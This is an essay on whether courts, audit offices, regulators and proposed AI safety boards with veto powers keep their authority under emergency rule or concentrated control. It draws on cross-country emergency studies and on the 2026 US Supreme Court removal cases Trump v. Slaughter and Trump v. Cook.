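# Whether independent oversight bodies with veto powers survive emergency rule and concentrated control

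## What a binding veto is and how it can be lost

A binding veto is a legal power to stop a decision from taking effect. A constitutional court holds one if it can strike down a president's decree. An audit office holds one if the treasury may not pay until the auditors approve. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have proposed safety boards that could halt the release of a dangerous system. Oversight bodies are courts, audit offices, regulators or boards like these that check another authority and should be independent of it.

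Oversight bodies with veto powers depend on other people to choose their members, approve their budgets and carry out their rulings. People rarely notice this dependence in normal times. It starts to matter when a ruler governs by emergency powers, or when one person or group gains control of the appointments, money and force on which the body relies. The ruler may be a president, a junta or the head of a company. Can a body with a veto still stop such a ruler, and if some can, how do they differ from those that can't?

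### Vetoes, delays, advice and reports

The binding veto is closely related to the idea of a "veto player" in political science. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the term for any person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the President must all agree to a new law, unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to pass it over the President's objection. This exception is an override, a lawful procedure by which another authority can set a veto aside. How difficult an override is depends on who holds the seats. A little over a third of one chamber is enough to protect the President's veto, while a group that controls two-thirds of both chambers can override it whenever it chooses.

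A power to delay is weaker than a veto. The British House of Lords once had a veto over legislation and lost most of it after refusing to pass the budget of 1909. According to UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts*, a short official account, the Act of 1911 let the Lords delay most bills for at most two years, and an Act of 1949 cut that to one. Delay can still constrain a government that is short of time, but the government knows when the delay will end and can plan for it. The 1911 Act kept the full veto for one kind of bill, a bill to extend the life of a Parliament, which a government would need to stay on without an election.

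Advice and reports are not binding. The standard statement on public audit is *The Lima Declaration* (1977), adopted by INTOSAI, the world organisation of national audit offices. It allows auditors to give expert opinions to parliament and the administration, but the administration alone is responsible for accepting or rejecting them. Auditors also publish an annual report. If their findings are not legally enforceable, auditors must take those findings to an authority that can act on them.

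Proposals for AI make a similar distinction. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of the most advanced AI systems, contrasts an evaluator inside a company with a bank supervisor. The evaluator has a desk in the building and perhaps a right to publish. The supervisor has funding that the bank cannot withhold after a disagreement, and a set of escalating steps that everybody knows in advance, from a question to a warning to an order. At the highest step, the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend. Only that last power is a veto, but the paper argues that it needs the secure funding and the known steps to be of use.

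### Before the act or after it

When a review happens is separate from whether it is binding. INTOSAI's declaration distinguishes pre-audit, a review before money is spent, from post-audit, a review afterwards. Pre-audit can prevent damage, but it creates a great deal of work and blurs responsibility, presumably because officials can point to the auditors' approval of their spending. The declaration treats post-audit as indispensable everywhere and leaves pre-audit to each country's circumstances, so an audit office can meet the international standard without having a veto.

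Courts often rule only after the government has acted. A judgment that annuls a decree is binding and stops it from having further effect, but it cannot undo the months of enforcement that came before. The International Law Association's final report on states of emergency gives the example of France in 2020, where nobody referred the law declaring a health emergency to the Constitutional Council before it took effect, and judges ruled on constitutional questions about it only months later.

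The difference between a veto before the act and a review after it could be even greater with AI. *Who Can Say No?* says that an audit "arrives after the training run", the long computation that produces a model. A later review can still block the model's release, but it cannot prevent the model from existing or from being available to the people who built it.

### Emergency rule and concentrated control

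Emergency rule is government under powers that suspend or shorten ordinary procedures because of a declared or claimed crisis. The great majority of national constitutions provide for it. Typically the executive declares the emergency and then legislates by decree, while judicial review slows or narrows.

The definition includes the word "claimed" because some emergencies are never declared. The International Law Association distinguishes between emergencies that a state declares and reports to international bodies, emergencies that it declares only at home, and undeclared ones. Russia fought the second Chechen war under its ordinary laws on defence and terrorism, without declaring an emergency. Other governments have written emergency powers into permanent legislation. An undeclared emergency may well be harder for an oversight body to resist, because it lacks the legislative vote and expiry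 date that a declaration often brings.

Concentrated control means that one person or group controls the appointments, rules, money and enforcement on which an oversight body depends. It can exist without a crisis. A founder with most of a company's voting shares may have it, because the founder can choose the directors, rewrite the company's rules, set the safety team's budget and tell the engineers what to release. An elected president may have it too. *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (O'Donnell, 1998) described countries with reasonably fair elections where many leaders and voters thought governing was the executive's business alone and regarded any independent power as "an utter nuisance". The people in control need not be corrupt. O'Donnell, a political scientist who had talked with officials in several countries over many years, found that most believed they were serving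 the public good and took it for granted that informal rules trumped formal ones.

Emergency rule and concentrated control can reinforce each other, because a ruler may use an emergency to take over appointments and budgets. But control stays dispersed in a short emergency with a working legislature, and one person can control a company for decades without any emergency.

### Existing on paper and working

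A body has formal survival if it and its powers still exist in law. It has working survival if it can still block a decision the ruler wants and the decision stays blocked. O'Donnell's account of accountability makes the same distinction, since it requires agencies that are both "legally empowered" and "factually willing and able" to act. *Guardrails for Democracy* (Shein, Ellena and Brown, 2022), a guide for independent public institutions, similarly describes legal independence as foundational but insufficient.

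An invented example shows how a body can keep one and lose the other. Suppose a country has a Contracts Office, whose three members must approve every large public contract before the treasury pays. In a normal year it reviews 1,000 contracts and refuses 50. Then an earthquake strikes, and the president decrees that reconstruction contracts need no approval. Ministries soon find that they can classify almost any contract as reconstruction. The next year only 200 contracts reach the office, and it refuses 10.

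The office keeps the same members, salaries and statute, and its members still report a refusal rate of 5 percent each year. But when they reject a contract for a presidential airport, the transport ministry files it again as a reconstruction project and the treasury pays within the week. The office fully survives in form, and it can still stop contracts that nobody powerful cares about, but it no longer survives in practice. This loss would not be visible in either the statute or the refusal rate.

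A year with no vetoes is just as hard to interpret. The ruler may have expected a refusal and never made the worst proposals, in which case the veto is working very well, or the members may approve whatever they receive. Tsebelis explains exactly how a veto can be legally intact and make no difference, which he calls absorption. Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 10, and everyone prefers whichever option is nearer to their own favourite point. If the status quo is at 2 and someone proposes a move to 8, everyone whose favourite lies above the midpoint, 5, prefers the change.

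Now suppose the president's favourite point is 6, the ruling party's is 9 and the court's is 7. All three want the change. Whenever the president and party both prefer a proposal to the status quo, their favourite points lie on the same side of the midpoint between the two. The court's point lies between theirs, so it is on that side too, and the court will never block a change they have both accepted. If the court's favourite point were 3 instead, it would prefer the status quo and use its veto.

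A ruler who can fill a court with people of similar views therefore does not need to change its powers. But the model treats a servile court the same as an honest one that happens to agree with the ruler. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the judges were chosen and what happens when they disagree.

A binding veto also requires that the decision stay stopped. President Mitterrand of France, facing a hostile majority in parliament, refused to sign the government's ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. This was lawful, and the French system was arguably designed for parliament to prevail, but counting the refused signatures as successful vetoes would misstate the outcome.

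### Five ways to lose a veto

A veto that works can stop working in five ways:

- The ruler replaces the members with people who will approve what the ruler wants.
- The ruler exempts a class of decisions from review and leaves the body itself in place.
- The ruler cuts off the money or information that the members need to do their work.
- The ruler, or a friendly legislature, changes the founding rule so that the body loses its veto or ceases to exist.
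- The ruler ignores the veto, and others carry out the decision anyway.

These ways of losing a veto can overlap. The Contracts Office lost power through an exemption, meaning a rule or practice that takes a class of decisions out of a body's reach, and the airport contract also came close to plain defiance. Some can happen without a crisis or an autocrat. According to Shein and colleagues, Canada's Auditor General complained to a parliamentary committee in 2019 that departments under audit helped decide the audit office's budget. In Guatemala, an international commission against impunity investigated President Jimmy Morales, who then declined to renew its mandate when it ran out in 2019. Neither body had a veto in the strict sense, but a veto would not have protected the Canadian office's budget or the Guatemalan commission's mandate.

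There are legal safeguards against most items on the list. Removal protection means that members can lose their posts only for stated causes or by a stated procedure. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by putting it in a constitution that only a special majority can amend. INTOSAI asks for constitutional rules on the removal of auditors, a separate budget heading, access to all financial records, and audit of all public money, including money a government has left out of the budget. Together, these safeguards cover replacement, the founding rule, money, information and one common form of exemption.

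Defiance is harder to guard against. The declaration calls for a supreme court to protect the auditors, but this helps only if the ruler obeys the court. In the declaration's 1998 foreword, INTOSAI's secretary general, Franz Fiedler, concedes that independent audit needs well-functioning legal institutions, and that these exist only in a democracy under the rule of law. This seriously limits how far the same protections can be relied on under emergency rule.

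When a ruler defies a veto, the outcome depends on the enforcers, meaning anyone whose cooperation the ruler needs to carry out the vetoed decision, such as officials, soldiers, banks, engineers or foreign funders. For example, auditors have a working veto if the treasury clerk will not pay without their stamp. O'Donnell observed that agencies can rarely be effective in isolation, and that in major cases they usually depend on courts or on a legislature willing to impeach. He also thought that executives of the kind he described tend to ignore such agencies in the short term, and to eliminate, co-opt or neutralise them over the longer term. If so, defiance may be an early sign of trouble as well as a last resort.

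In Nigeria, the legislature acted as the veto body. In November 2014 the House of Representatives refused to extend a state of emergency in three north-eastern states and the Senate never reached a decision, so the emergency legally lapsed. The International Law Association cites a US State Department report that found the lapse had "little to no effect on day-to-day operations" there.

An oversight body can also keep its veto and use it badly. Capture is control of the body by the people it should check, or by one party after it has left office. A government that expects to lose an election may fill a court with loyalists on long terms, and the court may then block the next government. The court's veto has clearly survived in working form, but the new government has good reason to resent it.

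### Three kinds of body for AI

Proposals for a veto over advanced AI involve three kinds of body. One is a board inside the organisation that builds the system. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sketches such a board for a single large project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). The board could order the project to stop developing or deploying a model. Its authority would be limited as far as possible to technical safety, so that it did not become a centre of power itself. For instance, it would not have the final say on whether to negotiate with adversaries after a pause.

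The usual argument for an internal oversight body is that it separates the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, so commercial pressure influences the assessment less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI developers' plans for handling severe risks, found that most developers lacked any such mechanism. Even where such a board exists, whoever controls the company may also control the board's seats, budget and rules.

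A licensed private auditor is an outside firm that a government authorises to examine AI systems. It has a binding veto only if the law forbids a developer to proceed without its certificate. Without such a law, it can only report its findings. It depends on the state for its licence and, if the developer pays its fees, on the developer for income.

The third kind is a public regulator whose permission a developer needs. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes this as approval regulation, on the model of the American authorities for aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The company must demonstrate safety before it may market the product. The aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies. For AI, the paper proposes starting earlier, with developers making a safety case for a model's release before they begin developing it. The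 developer does not fund such a regulator, but the regulator depends on the government that appoints its heads and on the legislature that wrote its statute. In an emergency, that government may want a system that the regulator has refused to approve.

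## What cross-country data show about emergencies and checks on power

Large studies of emergency rule mostly compare whole countries, not individual oversight bodies. They estimate how much more often democracies deteriorate during emergencies, and give some idea of which rules and crises make this more likely. They provide much less evidence about whether a particular court or audit office kept its veto.

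### Democratic decline under emergencies

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Lührmann and Rooney argue that an emergency lets a leader bypass ordinary constraints while appearing to follow the constitution.

The political scientists Lührmann and Rooney had described their method a year earlier in an article for the politics site Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured erosion with ratings from V-Dem, an institute that collects assessments from more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings showed 54 cases over about forty years in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. Some democracies ended suddenly, for instance in a coup, but in most cases an elected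 leader gradually weakened the constraints on the office. Lührmann and Rooney matched the ratings with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for other factors, such as economic development and inequality.

The first edition of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent. Both editions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the later edition's higher figure presumably comes from changes to the data or the statistical model. If such revisions can move the estimate by 16 points, both figures are best treated as approximate.

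The article also reports that 86 percent of democracies in which a serious decline coincided with an emergency collapsed. It gives no collapse rate for serious declines without an emergency, most of which may also end in collapse.

The importance of a 75 percent increase depends on the starting risk. Suppose a democracy has a 4 percent chance of eroding in any normal year. That number is invented but plausible, since 54 cases among 60 countries over 43 years would be about 2 percent a year if all of them had been democracies throughout, and more if some had not.

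Raising the annual risk of erosion by three-quarters takes it from 4 percent to 7 percent. In a five-year emergency, a country's chance of avoiding erosion would then be 0.93⁵, or about 70 percent, compared with 0.96⁵, or about 82 percent, in normal times. About 12 more countries in every 100 would therefore experience erosion. A short emergency adds much less risk. If it ended after a year and the annual risk immediately returned to 4 percent, the five-year chance of avoiding erosion would be about 79 percent.

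Researchers sometimes use "more likely" to mean higher odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. That would make almost no difference here. If the 75 percent refers to odds, the yearly risk is 6.8 percent instead of 7, and the five-year chance still rounds to 70 percent. The first edition's 59 percent, read as an increase in probability, gives a five-year chance of 72 percent. The distinction matters more for a country already in serious trouble. If its risk starts at 40 percent, a 75 percent increase in probability raises it to 70 percent, while the same increase in odds raises it to only 54 percent.

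### Whether emergencies cause the decline

Governments choose when to declare emergencies, and those that already intend to weaken democracy may declare more of them. This selection alone could produce the association between emergencies and democratic decline, even if emergencies had no effect.

For example, suppose would-be autocrats have a 12 percent yearly risk of eroding democracy and other governments have a 2 percent risk, with or without an emergency. If half the governments under an emergency are would-be autocrats, compared with a fifth of the rest, the average risk is 7 percent under an emergency and 4 percent otherwise. These are the same figures as before, but here ending the emergency would not reduce the risk. Lührmann and Rooney recognized this problem in their first edition, where they compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and also make it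 worse.

There is good evidence that governments that formally invoke emergencies differ from those that don't. During the pandemic, some governments issued derogations, which are formal notices that they were suspending some of their human rights obligations. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that states whose democracies were already gradually weakening, known as backsliding states, were more likely to issue them. But the backsliding states that issued derogations were less likely to adopt abusive and discriminatory policies, so openly invoking an emergency isn't always a bad sign.

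In *This time is different?*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examine which governments declared emergencies in the first wave of the pandemic. They report that, in democracies and autocracies alike, the main factor was how much discretionary power the government stood to gain, and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

A crisis can also lead to both a state of emergency and a decline in democracy. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. An economic crisis might well damage a democracy by itself, and adjusting for a country's level of development would not necessarily account for a sudden crash.

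Other problems with the data would make emergencies look less harmful than they are. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments used executive decrees during the pandemic as a substitute for declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes five formerly stable democracies whose governments similarly used powers equivalent to emergency powers without the legal label. All five later became substantially more autocratic, so they can't show how often this happens. But if a study counts countries like these as having no emergency, its comparison group includes a good deal of emergency rule, which shrinks the measured difference between countries with and without emergencies.

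Individual cases can show how an emergency contributes. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan of Turkey declared an emergency, which under the constitution at the time allowed him to issue decrees with the force of law. According to Lührmann and Rooney's article, his government fired more than 140,000 people and shut down 1,500 civil groups. Erdoğan may have wanted to do much of this anyway, but the emergency let him do it faster. Selection therefore probably explains part of the 75 percent, but probably not all of it.

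### Natural disasters and man-made crises

In *State of Emergency* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt analyse natural disasters separately from terrorism and domestic turmoil because governments can't cause earthquakes, but their actions heavily influence terrorism and turmoil. Comparing the two kinds of emergency gives a partial test of whether emergency powers are harmful in themselves.

Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied emergencies in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with a decline in democracy, but those declared over natural disasters were not.

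If extra powers were enough to damage a democracy, emergencies after floods and earthquakes should have done some damage too. The result suggests that the type of crisis, or the type of government responding to it, matters a great deal. It is not conclusive, because disaster emergencies may be shorter or cover only one region, and an insurgency can harm a democracy even without a declared emergency.

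Disasters can be dangerous where democracy is weak. A hurricane struck the Dominican Republic shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president in 1930. Bjørnskov and Voigt recount how Trujillo, who went on to rule for decades, used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law.

Peltz also found less abuse in countries with an independent high court, and in those where opposition parties could investigate the government. This suggests that oversight bodies can restrain emergency rule, but a government that tolerates an independent court is probably already less inclined to abuse its powers, so the court may explain only part of the difference.

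### Which emergency rules invite abuse

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) built an Index of Emergency Powers in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* to compare what 351 current and defunct constitutions permit. Each constitution's score is the average of six components, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher scores mean more power for the executive.

Three components measure how easy it is to declare an emergency:

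- who can declare it
- who must approve it
- which events can justify it

The other three measure what the government gains:

- whether it can dissolve parliament
- whether it can suspend basic rights
- whether it can censor the media or seize property without due compensation

In an invented constitution, the government can declare an emergency over internal security, which scores 1 for who declares and 1 for the justification. The legislature must approve the declaration, which scores 0. The government can suspend some rights, which scores two-thirds, but it cannot dissolve parliament, censor or expropriate. The total is 2.67 out of 6, or 0.44. Without the approval requirement, the score would be 0.61.

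Real constitutions vary about as widely. Ghana's 1957 constitution scored 0.14 and its 1969 constitution 0.51. Surprisingly, democracies and autocracies have the same average, 0.31. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that autocrats may be able to overstep the written limits without political consequences.

Some formal checks have become more common. In 1950, 44 percent of emergency constitutions required someone other than the declarer to approve an emergency, and by 2017, 56 percent did. The share that explicitly forbids dissolving the legislature during an emergency rose from 3.9 percent in 1979 to 15 percent in 2017.

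A legislature's approval is a check on emergency power only if the legislature might refuse. Bjørnskov and Voigt sorted the constitutions into six families by their emergency rules and placed Hungary's 2011 constitution in the "strong legislature" family, despite its overall score of 0.71. Hungary's parliament had the power to refuse, but in 2020 it passed a law that let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, as Arnhart (2020) recounts in *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic*.

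Still, written rules seem to make some difference. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, followed 850 emergencies to see how quickly countries regained their earlier institutional quality and civil liberties. A fair share recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and some countries may never have recovered in practice.

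Some governments break emergency rules even when those rules are permissive. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024), which Bjørnskov and Voigt wrote with Mahdi Khesali, classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13 percent) as unlawful. An emergency counts as unlawful if the government declares it improperly, exceeds its emergency powers or keeps it going past the constitutional limit. Unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocrats.

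The other 87 percent may also have caused harm, because a constitution that permits nearly everything is hard to violate. A ruler could do great damage under such a constitution without being counted among the 115.

The index also has no component covering who reviews the legality of a government's actions once an emergency has begun, an important omission for vetoes. Bjørnskov and Voigt list this among the questions every emergency constitution must answer, but they knew of no dataset that tracked it over time. They do cite legal scholars who consider courts' record of restraining emergency governments dismal.

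### Courts and legislatures in the pandemic

Evidence from 2020 is more favourable to the courts. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed over a hundred countries' responses to the pandemic. They were testing the idea, associated with the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, that law can't really constrain an executive in a crisis. They concluded that courts, legislatures and regional governments all played important roles in constraining national executives.

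Some courts insisted that governments follow the proper procedure for invoking emergency powers, and others weighed restrictions on rights against public health. In *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, a shorter account of the survey, Ginsburg and Versteeg add that courts ordered governments to do more against the virus and supervised decisions to postpone elections.

Arnhart cites three court rulings that limited government emergency measures. Kosovo's Constitutional Court ruled that lockdown decrees restricting individual rights needed the legislature's approval. Israel's Supreme Court ruled similarly on using mobile phone data to track infected people. Germany's Constitutional Court held that the government could not deny freedom of assembly to people who kept a proper distance from one another.

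These rulings were binding, but the ones from Kosovo and Israel stopped a measure only until the legislature approved it. A government with a loyal majority could comply fully and still get what it wanted. The survey is good evidence that courts can act during an emergency, but it does not measure how often they stop a determined ruler.

A pandemic is also a relatively favourable setting for checks on power. Ginsburg and Versteeg point out that it moves slowly, that information is dispersed, and that the national government needs local governments to carry out its policies. Local governments are enforcers in the sense used earlier, and a president who needs their help has to bargain with them. Ginsburg and Versteeg expect the executive to be less constrained in a security crisis.

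According to Arnhart's summary of the survey, only 43 percent of countries with constitutional emergency provisions had used them to declare an emergency over the virus. At least ten countries, all authoritarian, relied entirely on executive action with no clear legal basis. *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021), a study for the democracy organisation International IDEA, found that courts and legislatures generally provided oversight in democracies. In backsliding democracies and authoritarian regimes, oversight was often absent, limited or ineffective because the institutions lacked independence, authority or capacity.

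Houlihan and Underwood add that the timing of reviews made these weaknesses worse. Legislative inquiries were slow and often took place only after the emergency had ended, too late to stop anything.

### The missing data on vetoes

These studies measure democracy, compliance with the constitution or checks in general, and none follows a set of veto-holding bodies through an emergency to see which kept their power. A country's democracy rating might fall because the government jails journalists, even though its constitutional court still blocks decrees. It might also fall only slightly when a ruler fills the court with allies. Ginsburg and Versteeg come closest because they recorded what courts did, but their survey dates from the first months of a pandemic, so it can't show whether the decisions courts blocked stayed blocked.

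This research barely covers audit offices. The World Bank and the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports national audit offices, have both surveyed how independent these offices are. But the imaginary Contracts Office would do well on many questions about independence despite having lost its working veto.

A better study would start with a list of bodies that held a binding veto before an emergency. It would record every refusal that mattered to the ruler, whether the government obeyed, and whether it later pursued the same measure by another route. It would also have to include proposals that the ruler dropped expecting a refusal, which would be by far the hardest to count.

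## Replacing the people who hold the veto

The simplest way for a government to get past a veto is to replace the person who holds it. The oversight body keeps its powers, and the government does not have to amend a statute or openly defy a ruling. Chile's military government did this when it replaced a comptroller who would not approve a decree. The usual defence is to protect members from removal. The strength of that protection depends on who may dismiss a member, for what causes and after what hearing, as well as who reviews the dismissal and whether the member stays in office during the review.

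The last of these gets little attention, but it can decide the outcome. Suppose two of the three members of a Contracts Office refuse to approve an airport the president wants. The law allows dismissal only for misconduct, so the president falsely accuses one of them of misconduct, dismisses her and gives her seat to a friend. The next day the office approves the airport by two votes to one. Fifteen months later a court rules that the dismissed member did nothing wrong and awards her back pay, but the airport is already half built. If a judge had let her keep the seat until the ruling, the refusal would have stood for those fifteen months under the same statute.

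### Two rulings on one day

The US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided 6–3 on 29 June, lets the President dismiss at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided 5–4 the same day, kept removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and its statute allowed the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 the commission had two Republicans, two Democrats and a vacancy, so each side could block the other. President Trump dismissed both Democrats, one of whom was Rebecca Slaughter. He alleged none of the causes in the statute and told them that their service was inconsistent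 with his administration's priorities.

Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, and that he can answer for the officers who help him use it only if he can remove them. Roberts cited the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and a 1926 ruling about a dismissed postmaster. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and Roberts classed all three as executive. The Court therefore struck down the protection from removal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it because the Court then considered the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial.

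The President can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar agencies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The same would presumably be true of a new AI regulator that wrote and enforced rules.

On 20 August 2025 the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency posted a letter alleging that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Less than half an hour later the President demanded her resignation on social media, and on 25 August he wrote to her that he was removing her. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause".

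The government's lawyers made three main arguments, each of which attacked a different step of the protection:

- On review, they argued that only the President could decide what counted as cause. The Supreme Court held that judges must interpret the word.
- On cause, they argued that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough. The Court required something substantial, judged partly by how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the job. It also rejected Cook's own, much narrower definition.
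- On staying in office, they argued that even a wrongly dismissed governor had to leave and perhaps collect back pay later. The Court held that a judge may keep her in the post if she has a good enough case.

Roberts thought accepting any one of these arguments would in effect turn for-cause protection into at-will employment. But the Court based its decision on the hearing. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post telling her to resign did not meet that standard, though an exchange of documents would have.

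He also said that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and the risk would weigh on every vote. A weak standard could therefore let a ruler get compliance from a board without dismissing anyone.

### The early national banks

The two cases differ because of the First and Second Banks of the United States, both long closed. Congress chartered them in 1791 and 1816 and put them largely beyond the President's control. The President appointed five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the rest. Roberts concluded that the founding generation wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and that the Federal Reserve continues their arrangement.

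Justices on both sides found this hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and asked how history could support "both a categorical rule and a carveout". Clarence Thomas argued that the early banks were private corporations with no regulatory power, while the Federal Reserve's board regulates much of the economy. He would have let the President remove governors at will.

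Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only monetary policy should qualify for protection if the founders knew that some government functions needed shelter from politics. She also noted that the Federal Reserve can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks a lot like the enforcement power that led the Court to end the FTC's protection. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that Brett Kavanaugh was the only other justice who fully endorsed Roberts's approach in both cases. Kavanaugh gave a historical reason and a practical one, which was his fear that even temporary doubt about the central bank's status could cause turmoil in the world economy.

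The charge of inconsistency is strong. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, and the Federal Reserve plainly does that. It is protected because of its ancestry, and Roberts declined to say in a footnote in *Cook* that Congress could give it new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. A new oversight body would have much more difficulty finding an ancestor from the 1790s.

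The Court left open the position of three groups: judges of specialised courts inside the executive branch, such as the Tax Court; "inferior officers", who work under an agency's heads; and ordinary civil servants. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) suggests that protection might survive for inferior officers such as administrative law judges, because the President can now control their superiors. Sotomayor was less hopeful, noting that the government had not denied that its logic extended to inferior officers.

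### Cook's case since the ruling

The Court left the President free to try again to fire Cook, and he did. By 7 August the White House had demanded that Cook respond to the allegations (ABC News, *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook*, 2026). In October the President set up a committee of inquiry and scheduled a hearing for 5 November that Cook "shall" attend (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Roberts had mentioned a "committee of inquiry" under President Taft as an example of more process than the law required.

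Cook denies the fraud, and prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October. Her lawyers' reply, reported at that time, called the committee "demonstrably biased" and said she would be at meetings in Europe on the day of the hearing (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, Associated Press). In mid-November Cook, who was still a governor, also declined to appear in December, saying the committee had already committed itself to an outcome (ABC News, 2026, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*).

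The committee will recommend whether there is cause, but the President appointed it and will make the decision. A right to a hearing can do little about a decision-maker who has already made up his mind, and Roberts conceded that Cook's answer might change nothing. But a hearing produces a specific charge and a record for a court to examine, and it takes time. By itself, the right is closer to a power of delay than to a veto. If the President dismisses Cook again, whether she keeps her seat will depend on how judges define "cause" and whether they let her stay while they decide.

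### Who holds the seat during the dispute

Slaughter and Cook both won in the lower courts, but only Cook kept her seat. A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement in July 2025. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 22 September in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), and she was still out of office when she lost her case nine months later. In Cook's case, the Court left the lower court's order in force while it considered the matter, so she remained a governor throughout. Samuel Alito complained in dissent that his colleagues had spent more than 280 days on an application they should have settled quickly.

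Other officials have had equally mixed results in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) lists two members of labour and civil service boards whom the Supreme Court kept out of office during their cases, and a head of the copyright office whom it allowed to stay. In the boards' case, the Court weighed the risk to the government of a removed officer continuing to exercise power against the officer's loss from being unable to do her job. That comparison omits the people whom the board protects. In her *Cook* opinion, Ketanji Brown Jackson did weigh the public's interest in an independent central bank. A court that treats a dismissal as a private employment dispute will naturally consider back pay an adequate remedy.

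The American inspectors general had even weaker protection. They audit and investigate federal departments from within and can report misconduct, but they cannot veto decisions. The President may remove them for almost any reason, but he must first give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed a large group of them at once without giving this notice. A federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them, reasoning that the President could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

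The President could also dismiss Cook again after a hearing, but she stayed in office. The important difference is that he must eventually show a substantial cause for removing her, which a court can reject. The inspectors general had a right to proper procedure but very little protection beyond that.

In April 2020 President Trump displaced an overseer without formally dismissing him. Congress had created a committee of inspectors general to oversee pandemic spending, and their colleagues chose Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general of the Defense Department, to lead it. About a week later the President named someone else the department's acting inspector general. Fine went back to being a deputy, which made him ineligible to lead the committee. The President did not have to state a cause or hold a hearing, because legally he had only filled a temporary post.

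El Salvador's constitutional judges had a veto, and in 2020 they used it to strike down several of President Nayib Bukele's emergency measures against the pandemic. On 1 May 2021 a new legislature, in which Bukele's party had a two-thirds majority, met for the first time and dismissed all five judges that night. The constitution allowed two-thirds of the legislature to dismiss them, but only for causes already defined in law. The legislators gave the judges no hearing. The judges ruled the same night that their removal was unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the court building.

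The legislature was replacing the judges of the only court with authority to review their dismissal, so the police settled who would hold the seats. The court kept all its formal powers, and four months later its new judges ruled that a president could run for immediate re-election, which most lawyers had understood the constitution to forbid.

### Accountability and independence

Roberts argued that the President should be able to remove agency heads at will so that voters know whom to punish for an agency's mistakes, since they cannot vote out a commissioner. He also argued that officials independent of the President are still subject to politics, because they often end up serving Congress instead. Strong protection from removal also makes capture by a departing government easier, because it preserves the choices of past presidents. Cook, whom President Biden appointed, has a term that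 runs until 2038 and could outlast three full presidential terms after his.

Sotomayor answered that a president with full control could use these agencies to punish enemies and reward allies. Congress had also given them broad powers because it expected them to be independent, and it can't easily take those powers back. Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, agreed that taking them back would be difficult. A president would probably veto any bill that shrank his new authority, so Congress would need enough votes to override him.

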